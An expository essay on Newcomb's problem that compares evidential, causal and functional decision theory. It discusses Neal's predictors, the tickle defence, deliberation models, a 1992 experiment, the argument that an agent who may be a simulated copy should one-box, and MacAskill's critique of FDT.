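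Even when a predictor cannot tell people apart, an agent's choice can be evidence about the prediction if the agent doesn't know what most people choose. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose the agent knows that 70% of people choose the same way, but not which way. The predictor does know, and fills the opaque box for everybody if most people one-box. Across the population, its two accuracies add up to 1, like those of Levi's predictor that always forecasts two-boxing. But an agent that considers itself typical, and starts with even odds on which choice is more common, should take its own one-boxing as evidence that most people one-box. The probability that they do, given that the agent one-boxes, is 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. By the same calculation, if the agent two-boxes, the probability that most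 people two-box is 0.7, so an EDT agent takes one box.

Real people know a great deal about themselves, and someone who thinks of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may reasonably doubt that the predictor foresaw it. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that seemingly unusual traits are common within them. Higher accuracy also helps, since it is easier to believe you are among the one in ten people a predictor gets wrong than among the one in ten thousand. He concedes that nobody is likely to find out whether a real experiment would meet his condition, and says he needs only a case that is easy to imagine.

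That is a good answer to Bermúdez, who asked for a full description and an explanation of the probabilities. It is a weaker answer to Mackie, who had a highly accurate predictor in mind. Neal doesn't claim that group statistics could make a predictor that accurate, and thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

### The tickle defence

An agent can also learn what the predictor saw by noticing its own intentions. Neal illustrates this with people who choose at random. Half of them settle on a 0.8 probability of taking one box, and the other half on 0.2. A predictor that can tell the halves apart, and forecasts each person's more likely choice, is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But an agent that has settled on 0.8 can already deduce that the box is full, so it learns nothing more about the box from its choice.

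The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that rational agents in general can learn enough about themselves that their choices give them no further evidence. The usual illustration is similar to Nozick's gene case. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so a simple application of EDT tells her to abstain. According to the "tickle defence", the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, which is the tickle. Once Susan notices the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so under EDT she should smoke.

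Eells extended the idea to a "metatickle", a full description of the agent's own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Applied to Newcomb's problem, it has three steps:

1. Whatever feature of the agent the predictor detected can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. For an agent that knows these fully, the choice is equally probable with or without the feature.
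2. Independence works in both directions, so the choice doesn't change the probability that the agent has the feature.
3. The choice was evidence about the money only because it was evidence about the feature, so it doesn't change the probability of the million either.

An EDT agent with this much self-knowledge gives the million the same probability whichever act it considers, and takes both boxes.

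Critics dispute the first step. In Newcomb's problem everyone wants the money and believes the same things about the game, so the difference between one-boxers and two-boxers may lie in the decision rule they follow. Eells thought a common cause couldn't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this would be true only if everyone involved had avoided mistakes about decision theory. Whichever side is right, many careful thinkers have made such mistakes for decades.

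Neal describes a version of the smoking case in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and the lesion affects only which decision rule people follow. Susan can't infer from her desire to smoke that she has the lesion, so her choice is still evidence about it. Ahmed had dismissed lesions of this kind as absurd, because a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT agree in their case. Neal accepts this point about ordinary smokers but supposes that everyone in his version has heard of the correlation. His version is far-fetched as medicine but more plausible for Newcomb's problem, where a philosophy course could change how people choose between the boxes without changing how much they want a million dollars.

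Lewis agreed that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, such as someone who can't quite tell how strong their desires are before acting.

### Can deliberation supply the self-knowledge?

Eells's original argument left it unclear how an agent gets the self-knowledge it needs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tested the idea by modelling deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better under EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why Skyrms's agent often doesn't end up two-boxing and proposes a model in which the agent does.

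Let d be the probability of the million if the agent one-boxes, minus its probability if the agent two-boxes. One-boxing looks better under EDT when d is above 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Skyrms assumed that d is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as it becomes certain of either choice, because by then it knows its own mind. An undecided agent therefore leans towards one-boxing, but d shrinks as it grows more confident that it will one-box. When d reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and the agent's confidence stops rising. The agent remains almost certain that one box is right but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts out nearly certain it will take both boxes ends up fully committed to doing so.

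Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which would push the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this goes beyond EDT, since how much an agent dislikes delay isn't part of how it values the boxes. In his own model, d shrinks as the agent learns about itself, whichever act it currently favours, and the agent keeps thinking even when the acts look equally good. Suppose it starts by giving the million a probability of 0.9 if it one-boxes and 0.1 if it two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so it leans towards one box. If further reflection brings the probabilities to 0.5004 and 0.4996, one-boxing is worth $500,400 and two-boxing $500,600, so the agent now leans towards taking both. As long as d keeps shrinking, the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes.

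Khan confirms this result for Newcomb's problem but shows that the model doesn't reliably bring EDT and CDT together elsewhere. In Death in Damascus, a traveller tries to avoid Death, who has predicted which of two cities she will be in. On a plausible version of Huttegger's process, the probabilities she starts with affect where her deliberation ends. She reaches the answer given by a sophisticated version of CDT only if her deliberation follows a very particular path.

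Huttegger accepts that the model can fail in Newcomb's problem too. If the agent believes that the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does, introspection may never remove the connection between its choice and the box's contents. He considers this an uncomfortable position, because such an agent must think that something besides its own reasons is influencing its choice. A CDT agent can be in the same position, though it takes both boxes anyway.

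With Newcomb's payoffs, the tickle defence requires nearly complete self-knowledge. A predictor that is 77% accurate gives d a starting value of 0.54, and introspection has to remove more than 99.8% of that before EDT favours two-boxing. Because the prize is small, even a mediocre predictor can give an EDT agent reason to take one box, and the tickle defence is hard to use. People who know themselves well, but not perfectly, could still face the problem.

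### An experiment with a fictitious program

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of the problem in 1992, in a study that Neal discusses. The participants had just answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemma games for points worth a little money. The experimenters then told them that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing. According to the experimenters, 92% of those who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the participants, 65% took only Box B and 35% took both.

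No such program existed. If its record had been real, one-boxing would have been worth 230 points under EDT and two-boxing 62.5, so most participants chose as an EDT agent would. But they may have had other reasons, since only about a dollar was at stake and curiosity or amusement could have outweighed the money. The whole session took about 40 minutes, so they probably didn't think about this question for long. Shafir and Tversky suggested that some one-boxers may not have worked through what they would do if the box were full and if it were empty. In their Prisoner's Dilemma games, some people similarly cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, although they would have defected had they known it, whichever move it was.

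The participants also may not have faced a true Newcomb's problem. The program's claimed accuracy was 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, but Neal considers this difference minor. He is more concerned that nobody knows whether the participants had good reason to apply the program's record to themselves. Ahmed speculated that they thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, they could notice those inclinations themselves, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this. All 40 participants heard the same record, so their choices can't show whether a less impressive record would have changed anyone's mind.

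Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so it would probably do worse with new participants. But an EDT agent playing for 20 and 250 points needs the two accuracies to add up to only 1.08 to have reason to take one box, and these add up to 1.41. A real program using this rule could therefore be much less accurate and still give an EDT agent reason to take one box, as long as participants did not know the rule and so could not work out the prediction from their own answers.

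## What if the predictor works by simulating the agent?

Neal thinks near-perfect prediction requires simulating the participant's thoughts. If so, a CDT agent that knows it may be the simulation should take one box instead of two.

### Why near-perfect prediction may need a copy

The more a predictor measures about each person, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses, the less that person resembles the people whose choices it has already seen, so its past data helps less. Neal argues that to use that much detail, the predictor would have to know how brains work and calculate what that person's brain will do. Some people's choices also depend on small events, such as whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. To predict those choices correctly, the predictor must simulate each step of the person's thinking and the room they are sitting in.

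In Neal's version, the predictor scans the participant's brain and body, runs the simulation faster than real life, and fills the boxes before the participant starts to deliberate. If the computer is too slow, the predictor could slow down time for the participant, for example with a strong gravitational field. Neal accepts that this is far beyond current technology and that physics may rule out an exact copy of a brain, but he assumes for the sake of argument that the simulation is very close to perfect.

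The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came to a similar view by thinking about what a choice can depend on. In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, he imagines someone in front of the boxes whose mind wanders to a childhood summer camp. They count the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. People could base the choice on any memory they like, so a predictor that reliably foresees the choice should be able to foresee anything else they do. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after the computer science term for a problem whose solution would be enough to solve every other problem in its class.

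In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) adds that no test could tell a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of that person, since both would respond to every situation in the same way. He therefore sees no good reason to call one real and the other a mere model.

Lewis had already described simulation as the ideal method of prediction in his 1979 paper. He wrote that someone could find out whether he would take his thousand by putting a replica of him in a replica of his situation and watching. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed such replicas without asking how the agent could know that it was not a replica itself.

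### A CDT agent that may be the copy

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious, and its thoughts feel the same as the original's. Aaronson points out that you couldn't find out which one you are by pinching yourself, because the simulation would pinch itself too.

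An agent that can't tell whether it is the original or the simulated copy doesn't know what its choice will cause. If it is the original, its choice determines which boxes it takes, but if it is the copy, its choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box B.

| | The agent is the original | The agent is the copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the choice causes | The original takes one box or both | The predictor fills box B or leaves it empty |
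| Effect of one-boxing instead of two-boxing | The original gets $1,000 less | The original gets $1,000,000 more |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, since it is worse if the agent is the copy. A CDT agent therefore needs a probability. Let p be its probability of being the copy, and suppose it wants the original to have as much money as possible. It should one-box when

1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p) > 0

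p > 1/1,001, or about 0.001

With one original and one copy, Neal sets p at one half, so one-boxing is better by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The choice affects the money in the ordinary way, by causing something that happens later. Aaronson gives the same reason for one-boxing, without the calculation. He describes the original and the copy as "tethered together", with common interests, and says this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

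An EDT agent also takes one box here, but its expected gain is larger, at $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. It treats its own choice as evidence of what its counterpart will do, so when the accuracy is close to 1, it counts the benefit of both one-boxing. A CDT agent counts only the effect of its own choice, which is worth half as much. If the accuracy were 0.5, the agent's choice would give no evidence about its counterpart, and both theories would put the gain at $499,500.

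The accuracy doesn't appear in the CDT calculation, because Neal's predictor goes wrong only when the copy and the original choose differently. Neal also mentions another source of error, a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an accurate simulation. If the assistant made a mistake 30% of the time, the copy's one-boxing would raise the chance of a full box only from 30% to 70%. That increase is worth $400,000, so p would have to exceed about 0.0025.

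The argument also weakens the appeal to a friend who can see into the boxes and would always advise taking both. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, replies that the friend might not exist, if the predictor has simulated the agent but not the friend. A friend who does exist and understands the situation would advise taking one box, presumably because the friend can't tell whether the scene is real either.

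### What the calculation takes for granted

This argument requires the copy to be conscious. If the copy were a zombie (something that behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing), an agent that knows it is conscious would know it was the original. Neal would treat a zombie simulation like a prediction from group statistics and take both boxes. But only very strong doubts about functionalism would change the result. An agent that gives functionalism only a 1% chance of being true should still assign about half of that, a probability of 0.005, to being the copy. One-boxing is then worth about $4,000 more than two-boxing. An FDT agent doesn't need to assume that the copy is conscious, because it chooses as if fixing the output of both runs.

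The copy must also care about the original's money. It will never spend any of it, and the predictor will presumably shut it down soon after it chooses. If the copy cares only about what happens to itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it values, so the agent should decide as though it were the original, and a CDT agent then takes both boxes. Aaronson stipulates that the copy's goal is to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world. Neal argues that it would be bizarre for the copy not to care about the original, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the copy is never sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He says that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about very similar people, would have no reason to care about their own future self.

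An egoist can answer that she will become her future self, while the copy will never become the original. CDT alone therefore doesn't imply that the copy cares about what the original receives, so this has to be assumed. The copy needs to care only a little, though. If p is one half, it has to value each dollar the original receives at more than a tenth of a cent. Neal's 2006 paper also suggests a case that avoids the question, in which the agent always meant to give the money to a good cause, so the copy wants the cause to have it too.

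The agent also needs a sensible way to set p, and philosophers disagree about how to do this when the number of copies is uncertain. Aaronson illustrates the disagreement with a puzzle adapted from Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while you lie unconscious in a white room. If it lands tails, she wakes you. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each one in an identical white room. When you wake, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? Some people would still say one half, while others would put the odds at a thousand to one in favor of heads, because heads leads to a thousand times as many wakings.

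The same disagreement arises when the predictor has a 50% chance of using simulation. On the first approach, p is half of one half, or 1/4. On the second, the agent is equally likely to be an original with no copy, an original with a copy, or a copy, so p is 1/3. Both figures are hundreds of times higher than the threshold, so with Newcomb's payoffs the agent can take one box without settling the dispute.

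It matters more that p shouldn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do. Neal assumes that the choice provides no evidence about whether the agent is the copy. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes a case without this kind of independence. A CDT agent again doesn't know whether its choice will affect the box, but leaning towards two boxes is evidence that it will, and leaning towards one is evidence that it won't. Each tentative decision therefore gives the agent a reason to change its mind. Neal's agent avoids this problem when the predictor runs a single simulation.

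### Choosing at random when several simulations vote

A predictor that can't measure the agent's brain exactly might run several simulations, with randomness in each to represent what it doesn't know, and predict whatever most of them choose. Neal works out what the agent should do if there are three simulations and the agent can choose at random.

With a single simulation, randomising doesn't help. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, so does the copy, so box B is full with probability x. The average payoff is 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1. Aaronson gives the same formula for a predictor that fills the box with probability x.

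With three simulations, box B is full if at least two of the copies one-box. If each copy one-boxes with probability x, this happens with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³. When an agent rarely two-boxes, two of its copies will almost never do so in the same round, so it can sometimes collect the extra $1,000 with very little risk to the million. The average payoff is highest when x is about 0.99983, where it reaches $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the agent would get by always taking one box.

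The gain depends on the prizes. If box A held $100,000, the best probability of one-boxing would be about 0.983 and the gain about $843. Neal thinks even an eight-cent gain refutes the idea that the original and its copies are one person who must always make the same choice. If they had to choose alike, their best option would be to take one box every time.

Neal also checks whether an agent inside the experiment would want to randomise. With three copies and one original, its chance of being the original is one quarter, and one-boxing then costs $1,000. Its chance of being a copy is three quarters, but its choice then matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

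¾ × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero when x is about 0.99983. If x were any higher, the other copies would disagree too rarely and the agent would prefer to take both boxes, while at a slightly lower x it would prefer to take one. So the agent has no reason to move away from the probability that is best for the original.

But the formula also shows a problem for CDT. If the agent expects all its copies to take both boxes, x is 0 and the expected gain from one-boxing is −$250. No single copy can change the majority, so each has reason to take both boxes, and the original ends up with $1,000. Neal finds the good solution by asking which probability would be best for everyone to use, then checking that no one would want to depart from it. A CDT agent that starts out expecting its copies to two-box has no reason to look for that solution. With a single simulation this problem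 can't arise, because the copy's choice always determines what goes in the box.

### Could the predictor do without a copy?

Perhaps a predictor could foresee how many boxes someone will take without reproducing their thoughts, just as a cook can predict that a pot of water will boil without tracking its molecules. A reader of Aaronson's 2005 post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, so modelling a small part of the brain might be enough.

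Aaronson replied that the small part can't be picked out in advance, because the person could make the choice depend on any feeling or memory. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited powers of thought, can base a choice on anything they like. Aaronson then stated more carefully that the predictor must foresee the choice and anything that might affect it, and must therefore create another instance of the person, at least for the moment of choosing.

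In the class recorded in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student pressed Aaronson again, suggesting that a limited set of data would usually be enough, and Aaronson agreed that it probably would. He had once written a simple program to predict whether people would press "f" or "d" next. It was right between 70% and 80% of the time, because most people can't type randomly. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, even though he knew how it worked. But it was right only half the time for one student, which is no better than chance, and the student said he had "just used his free will".

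Neal and Aaronson need a predictor that would succeed even with people like that student. A short questionnaire might be enough to predict someone who settled the matter years ago. A predictor could even be right 99.99% of the time overall without simulating anyone, if hard-to-predict people were rare enough. Neal thinks they aren't that rare, and he writes in his 2006 paper that anyone who believes in a method other than simulation should at least hint at what it is. That is a reasonable demand of someone who stipulates near-perfect accuracy for everybody, but it doesn't show that the predictor must have simulated this particular agent, who may know that it is easy to predict.

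The first reader also pointed out that the argument could undermine itself. If it became famous and everyone accepted it, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew the argument and agreed with it. It wouldn't need to simulate anyone, so people would have no reason to think they might be copies, and a CDT agent would take both boxes. Aaronson conceded that "you can't rest on your laurels". But an agent that reasoned this far would fool a predictor that relied on the check. To stay accurate, the predictor would have to work out how many further steps of reasoning each person would take, which again requires a detailed model of their thinking.

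The low threshold for p also limits the force of the objection, because even if a predictor could manage without simulation, the agent may not know that it did. An agent that thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor ran one conscious copy of it should put p at no less than 0.005, which is enough for CDT to recommend one box. For CDT to recommend two boxes with Newcomb's payoffs, the agent needs reason to put the chance of such a copy below about one in 500. Knowing that the predictor used a questionnaire and last year's statistics would give it that reason, but knowing only that the predictor has never been wrong may not. The predictor's accuracy does not enter the CDT calculation directly, but it can still change a CDT agent's choice because it is evidence about the predictor's method.

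The agent might also suspect that there is no original agent and no money, and that the scene exists only in a computer. Neal says this would be a major worry in reality, but he sets it aside. It wouldn't give the agent a reason to prefer either choice, because without an original neither choice earns anything.

### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

In the standard problem, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, and the agent knows this. An agent that might be the simulated copy doesn't know it, because the predictor fills the boxes after the copy chooses. A two-boxer can therefore say that CDT recommends one box only because Neal and Aaronson have changed the problem. An assurance from the predictor that the agent is the original wouldn't restore the standard problem, because an accurate simulation would include the same assurance.

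Neal accepts that Newcomb's problem can be read strictly enough to rule out simulation. On that reading, he says, the problem cannot have a near-perfect predictor, because he thinks only simulation could make a predictor that good. If simulation is allowed, the problem is possible, but EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box. He argues that on either reading, the strong intuition for taking one box when the predictor is almost never wrong gives no support to EDT over CDT.

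The argument works only against people who accept that near-perfect prediction requires a conscious copy. A one-boxer can stipulate a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time by some other method, and tell the agent that no copy exists. Neal would ask what the method is, and the one-boxer may have no answer. But one-boxers don't have to defend that case, because EDT and CDT still disagree at accuracies that ordinary statistics can reach without a copy.

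## Should the advice depend on how the prediction is made?

Under EDT, an agent needs to know only how accurate the predictor is. Under FDT, it also needs to know how the predictor makes its forecasts, and it may take one box against one predictor and both boxes against another that is just as accurate.

### Three predictors with the same accuracy

Suppose three predictors are each right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and the agent knows nothing about itself that would change either figure. The first runs the agent's decision procedure on a computer and fills box B according to the output. The second reads the agent's source code and works out the choice without running it, as a programmer can often tell what a short program does by reading it. The third tests the agent for a gene that 99% of one-boxers have and 99% of two-boxers lack.

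| How the predictor makes its forecast | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's decision procedure | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Reasons about the agent's source code | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Tests for a gene that goes with one-boxing | one box | both boxes | both boxes |

The probability of the million is 99% if the agent one-boxes and 1% if it two-boxes, whichever predictor it faces, so an EDT agent always takes one box. A CDT agent takes both boxes every time, because its choice can't change what is in them. (Against the predictor that runs its procedure, it must also be sure that it isn't the simulated copy.)

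Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between a predictor and a lesion by giving the smoking case the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent would smoke in this case and one-box in Newcomb's problem, but neither CDT nor a simple version of EDT recommends both. To show that the cases differ, they point out that a CDT agent would gladly commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made, but would refuse to commit to not smoking, because no commitment can remove a lesion.

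### What it means for a prediction to depend on a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters "subjunctive dependence". It holds between two physical systems that compute the same function, a fixed rule that gives one output for each input. If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048, both display 7336. Neither affects the other, and they may have different designs, but someone who sees one display can be nearly certain what the other shows. The relation doesn't require a shared history, since one calculator could be made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic separately.

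An agent's decision procedure is also a function, which takes beliefs and goals and returns a choice. A predictor that models the procedure accurately computes the same function, whether in its head, on scratch paper or in a computer simulation. So when an FDT agent imagines one-boxing, it also imagines that the predictor expected this and that box B is 99% likely to be full.

Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. An FDT agent treats the gene test as mere correlation too, so it gives the million the same probability whichever act it considers, as a CDT agent does, and takes both boxes. Ordinary causal effects also count as subjunctive dependence, so an FDT agent considers everything that a CDT agent does, plus whatever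 else depends on its decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also bases FDT on subjunctive dependence.

### Two ways to draw the dependence

A causal graph uses arrows to show what influences what. When the predictor models the agent's procedure, the graph has a node for the function that both of them compute:

```
                    ┌──> forecast ──> box B ──┐
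decision function ──┤                         ├──> payoff
                    └──> choice ──────────────┘
```

With the gene test, the forecast comes from somewhere else:

```
       ┌──> forecast ──> box B ───────────┐
gene ──┤                                  ├──> payoff
       └──> decision function ──> choice ─┘
```

A CDT agent imagines changing only its choice and the effects of that choice, so the contents of box B stay the same in both graphs. An FDT agent imagines changing the decision function, which changes the forecast in the upper graph but not in the lower one. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence, and in both graphs the choice is evidence about what box B contains.

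MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary variable a second node, for the mechanism that controls it. The mechanism behind the agent's choice is its decision rule, and an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the forecast. Let U be the payoff, D the choice and D̃ the decision rule, and let "do" mean that someone sets a variable from outside instead of learning its value. An agent then maximises one of these expected values:

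- EDT: E[U | D = d]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

When an EDT agent learns its choice, D, it also learns about its rule, and therefore about the forecast. A CDT agent treats the choice as something it sets. Setting D cuts the arrow from the rule to the choice, so the choice gives the agent no information about the forecast. Setting the rule, D̃, changes both the choice and the forecast.

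On this account, FDT differs from CDT by evaluating rules instead of single acts and by using a "logical" notion of causation instead of a physical one. Only the switch to rules matters in Newcomb's problem. The agent already had its rule when the predictor examined it, so a different rule would have physically caused a different forecast. A version of CDT that evaluates rules, which MacDermott and colleagues call updateless CDT, therefore also one-boxes.

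Logical causation matters when two programs with identical source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. If an agent imagines physically changing the rule in its own machine, the other program's rule stays the same, and defecting has the higher payoff. If it imagines the shared code producing a different rule wherever it runs, both programs change together, and cooperating has the higher payoff. Updateless CDT recommends defecting, and FDT recommends cooperating.

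MacDermott and colleagues think FDT has an "epistemic problem". An EDT agent can learn the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents choose. A CDT agent could in principle learn them from a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns choices that no predictor could foresee. But nobody can yet say, even in principle, what observations or experiments would let an FDT agent learn what depends on its function's output.

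### Can a small change in method flip the advice?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) objects that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve the agent's decision procedure. A predictor might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, know how the agent has acted in the past, or have painted the $1,000 box a colour the agent finds hard to resist. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should take both boxes in all these cases. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting the theory, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

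Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill in the comments that one-boxing isn't necessarily right every time the choice is evidence about what the box contains. He said FDT's supporters may want to one-box only when the prediction depends on the agent's function. Someone who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, said that you should take one box if the predictor uses features you can control by deciding, and both if it uses features like nationality. Another commenter added that if the predictor never fills the box for the English, an Englishman has no chance of the million and may as well take the $1,000.

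The nationality example makes these replies look stronger than they are, because EDT also recommends taking both boxes if you know your nationality and the predictor's rule. The gene test is a better example because the agent doesn't know the test result. Nearly all one-boxers in that case leave with $1 million and nearly all two-boxers with $1,000, so an FDT agent that knows it will two-box should expect to get $1,000. It can reply that people without the gene would have gained nothing by one-boxing, but a CDT agent makes the same argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

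This defence is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. That isn't true of the gene test. But if FDT's supporters use this defence, they can't argue for one-boxing just by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer.

Demski also suggested to MacAskill that even a prediction based on nationality might depend partly on the agent's reasoning. Perhaps 10% of Scots, including the agent, choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children. If the agent had reasoned differently, the others might have too. Demski granted that a change in only 10% of Scots might not alter the prediction, and that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than its supporters would like.

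MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates a trait from a prediction. Suppose a physical condition inclines people to one-box and also puts money in box B through some natural process. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that a person checks for the condition and puts in the money. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing in this case, because someone is now making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that a go-between should matter. The MIRI commenter replied that the go-between doesn't matter, since the condition still causes the choice and doesn't result from it. That seems right, because the gene test also involves someone making a prediction, and FDT still recommends taking both boxes there.

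Another version of the objection is harder to answer. In it, the physical condition gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a model of the agent. The accuracy and the payoffs stay the same, but at some point FDT switches from recommending both boxes to recommending one. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could change the advice. Demski and the MIRI commenter answered that every decision theory has switching points. Someone choosing the cheaper of two hotels will switch when one price rises past the other, however small the last increase. An EDT agent switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. A CDT agent's choice can also depend on the predictor's method, since the agent one-boxes if it knows that the predictor will wait and watch what it takes.

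Switching points do little harm when the two options are worth almost the same there. Suppose an FDT agent is unsure of the predictor's method, and let s be its probability that the predictor modelled its procedure instead of testing for the gene. If the predictor did model it, one-boxing raises the chance of the million from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. The agent should therefore one-box when

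980,000s > 1,000

s > about 0.00102

So one chance in 980 is enough, and at that probability the agent loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. But MacAskill's series of cases is about what the predictor does, and the agent may know exactly what that is. If a predictor either computes the agent's function or doesn't, one tiny change in the predictor moves the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests a gradual change, but they don't explain how to measure the dependence when a process only partly resembles the agent's procedure.

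### Is there a fact about which function a process computes?

MacAskill argues that whether a simulation runs the agent's procedure depends on how someone interprets its outputs. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but displays a minus sign wherever ours has none, and no sign wherever ours has a minus. If the sign means what it means here, the calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, the same physical machine computes the sums ours does. He concludes that FDT gives no definite advice.

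One commenter replied to MacAskill that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states match up one to one, and that FDT needs nothing more. If the agent outputs "two-box" while its simulation outputs "deux boites", the agent can treat these as the same choice. This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's rule for filling the box determines which output matters, and relabelling the outputs doesn't change who finds the million.

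The opposite problem is that too many processes may match. MacAskill says that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure, and an FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. Demski agreed that a successful account must rule this out, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He added that he needs facts about computation anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. Neal's argument about conscious copies, which assumes functionalism, depends on similar facts. Other views therefore share the difficulty, but an agent can apply EDT or CDT to the gene test without resolving it.

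### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

An FDT agent compares its options by supposing first that its function outputs "one box", and then that it outputs "both boxes". Only one of these is the function's real output, so the other supposition is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

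In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he found this a serious gap when he refereed their paper for a philosophy journal. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods, such as a largest prime number, but they do it to derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if its function output "both boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

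The supposition also seems to make the agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but some of them imply that the supposition is false. Schwarz adds that a supposition about a function applies at every time and place, so it's unclear what the agent should hold fixed. If changing the function's output in one problem also changes its output in others, FDT could recommend an act because a different act would be useful in another situation.

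Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only has to answer a narrow kind of question, about how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's output were different. People already answer such questions fairly well.

The comparison with an open conjecture helps because an agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know its function's output, so it can consider each possibility without seeing a contradiction. But a mathematician who asks what else is probably true if the conjecture is false is treating its falsehood as evidence, just as an EDT agent treats its choice as evidence. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski says that logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before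 anyone has proved or refuted them, has so far produced only "something closer in spirit to EDT". To get FDT's verdict on the gene test, an agent has to separate what depends on its function from what its function's output is merely evidence about, and logical induction doesn't yet do this.

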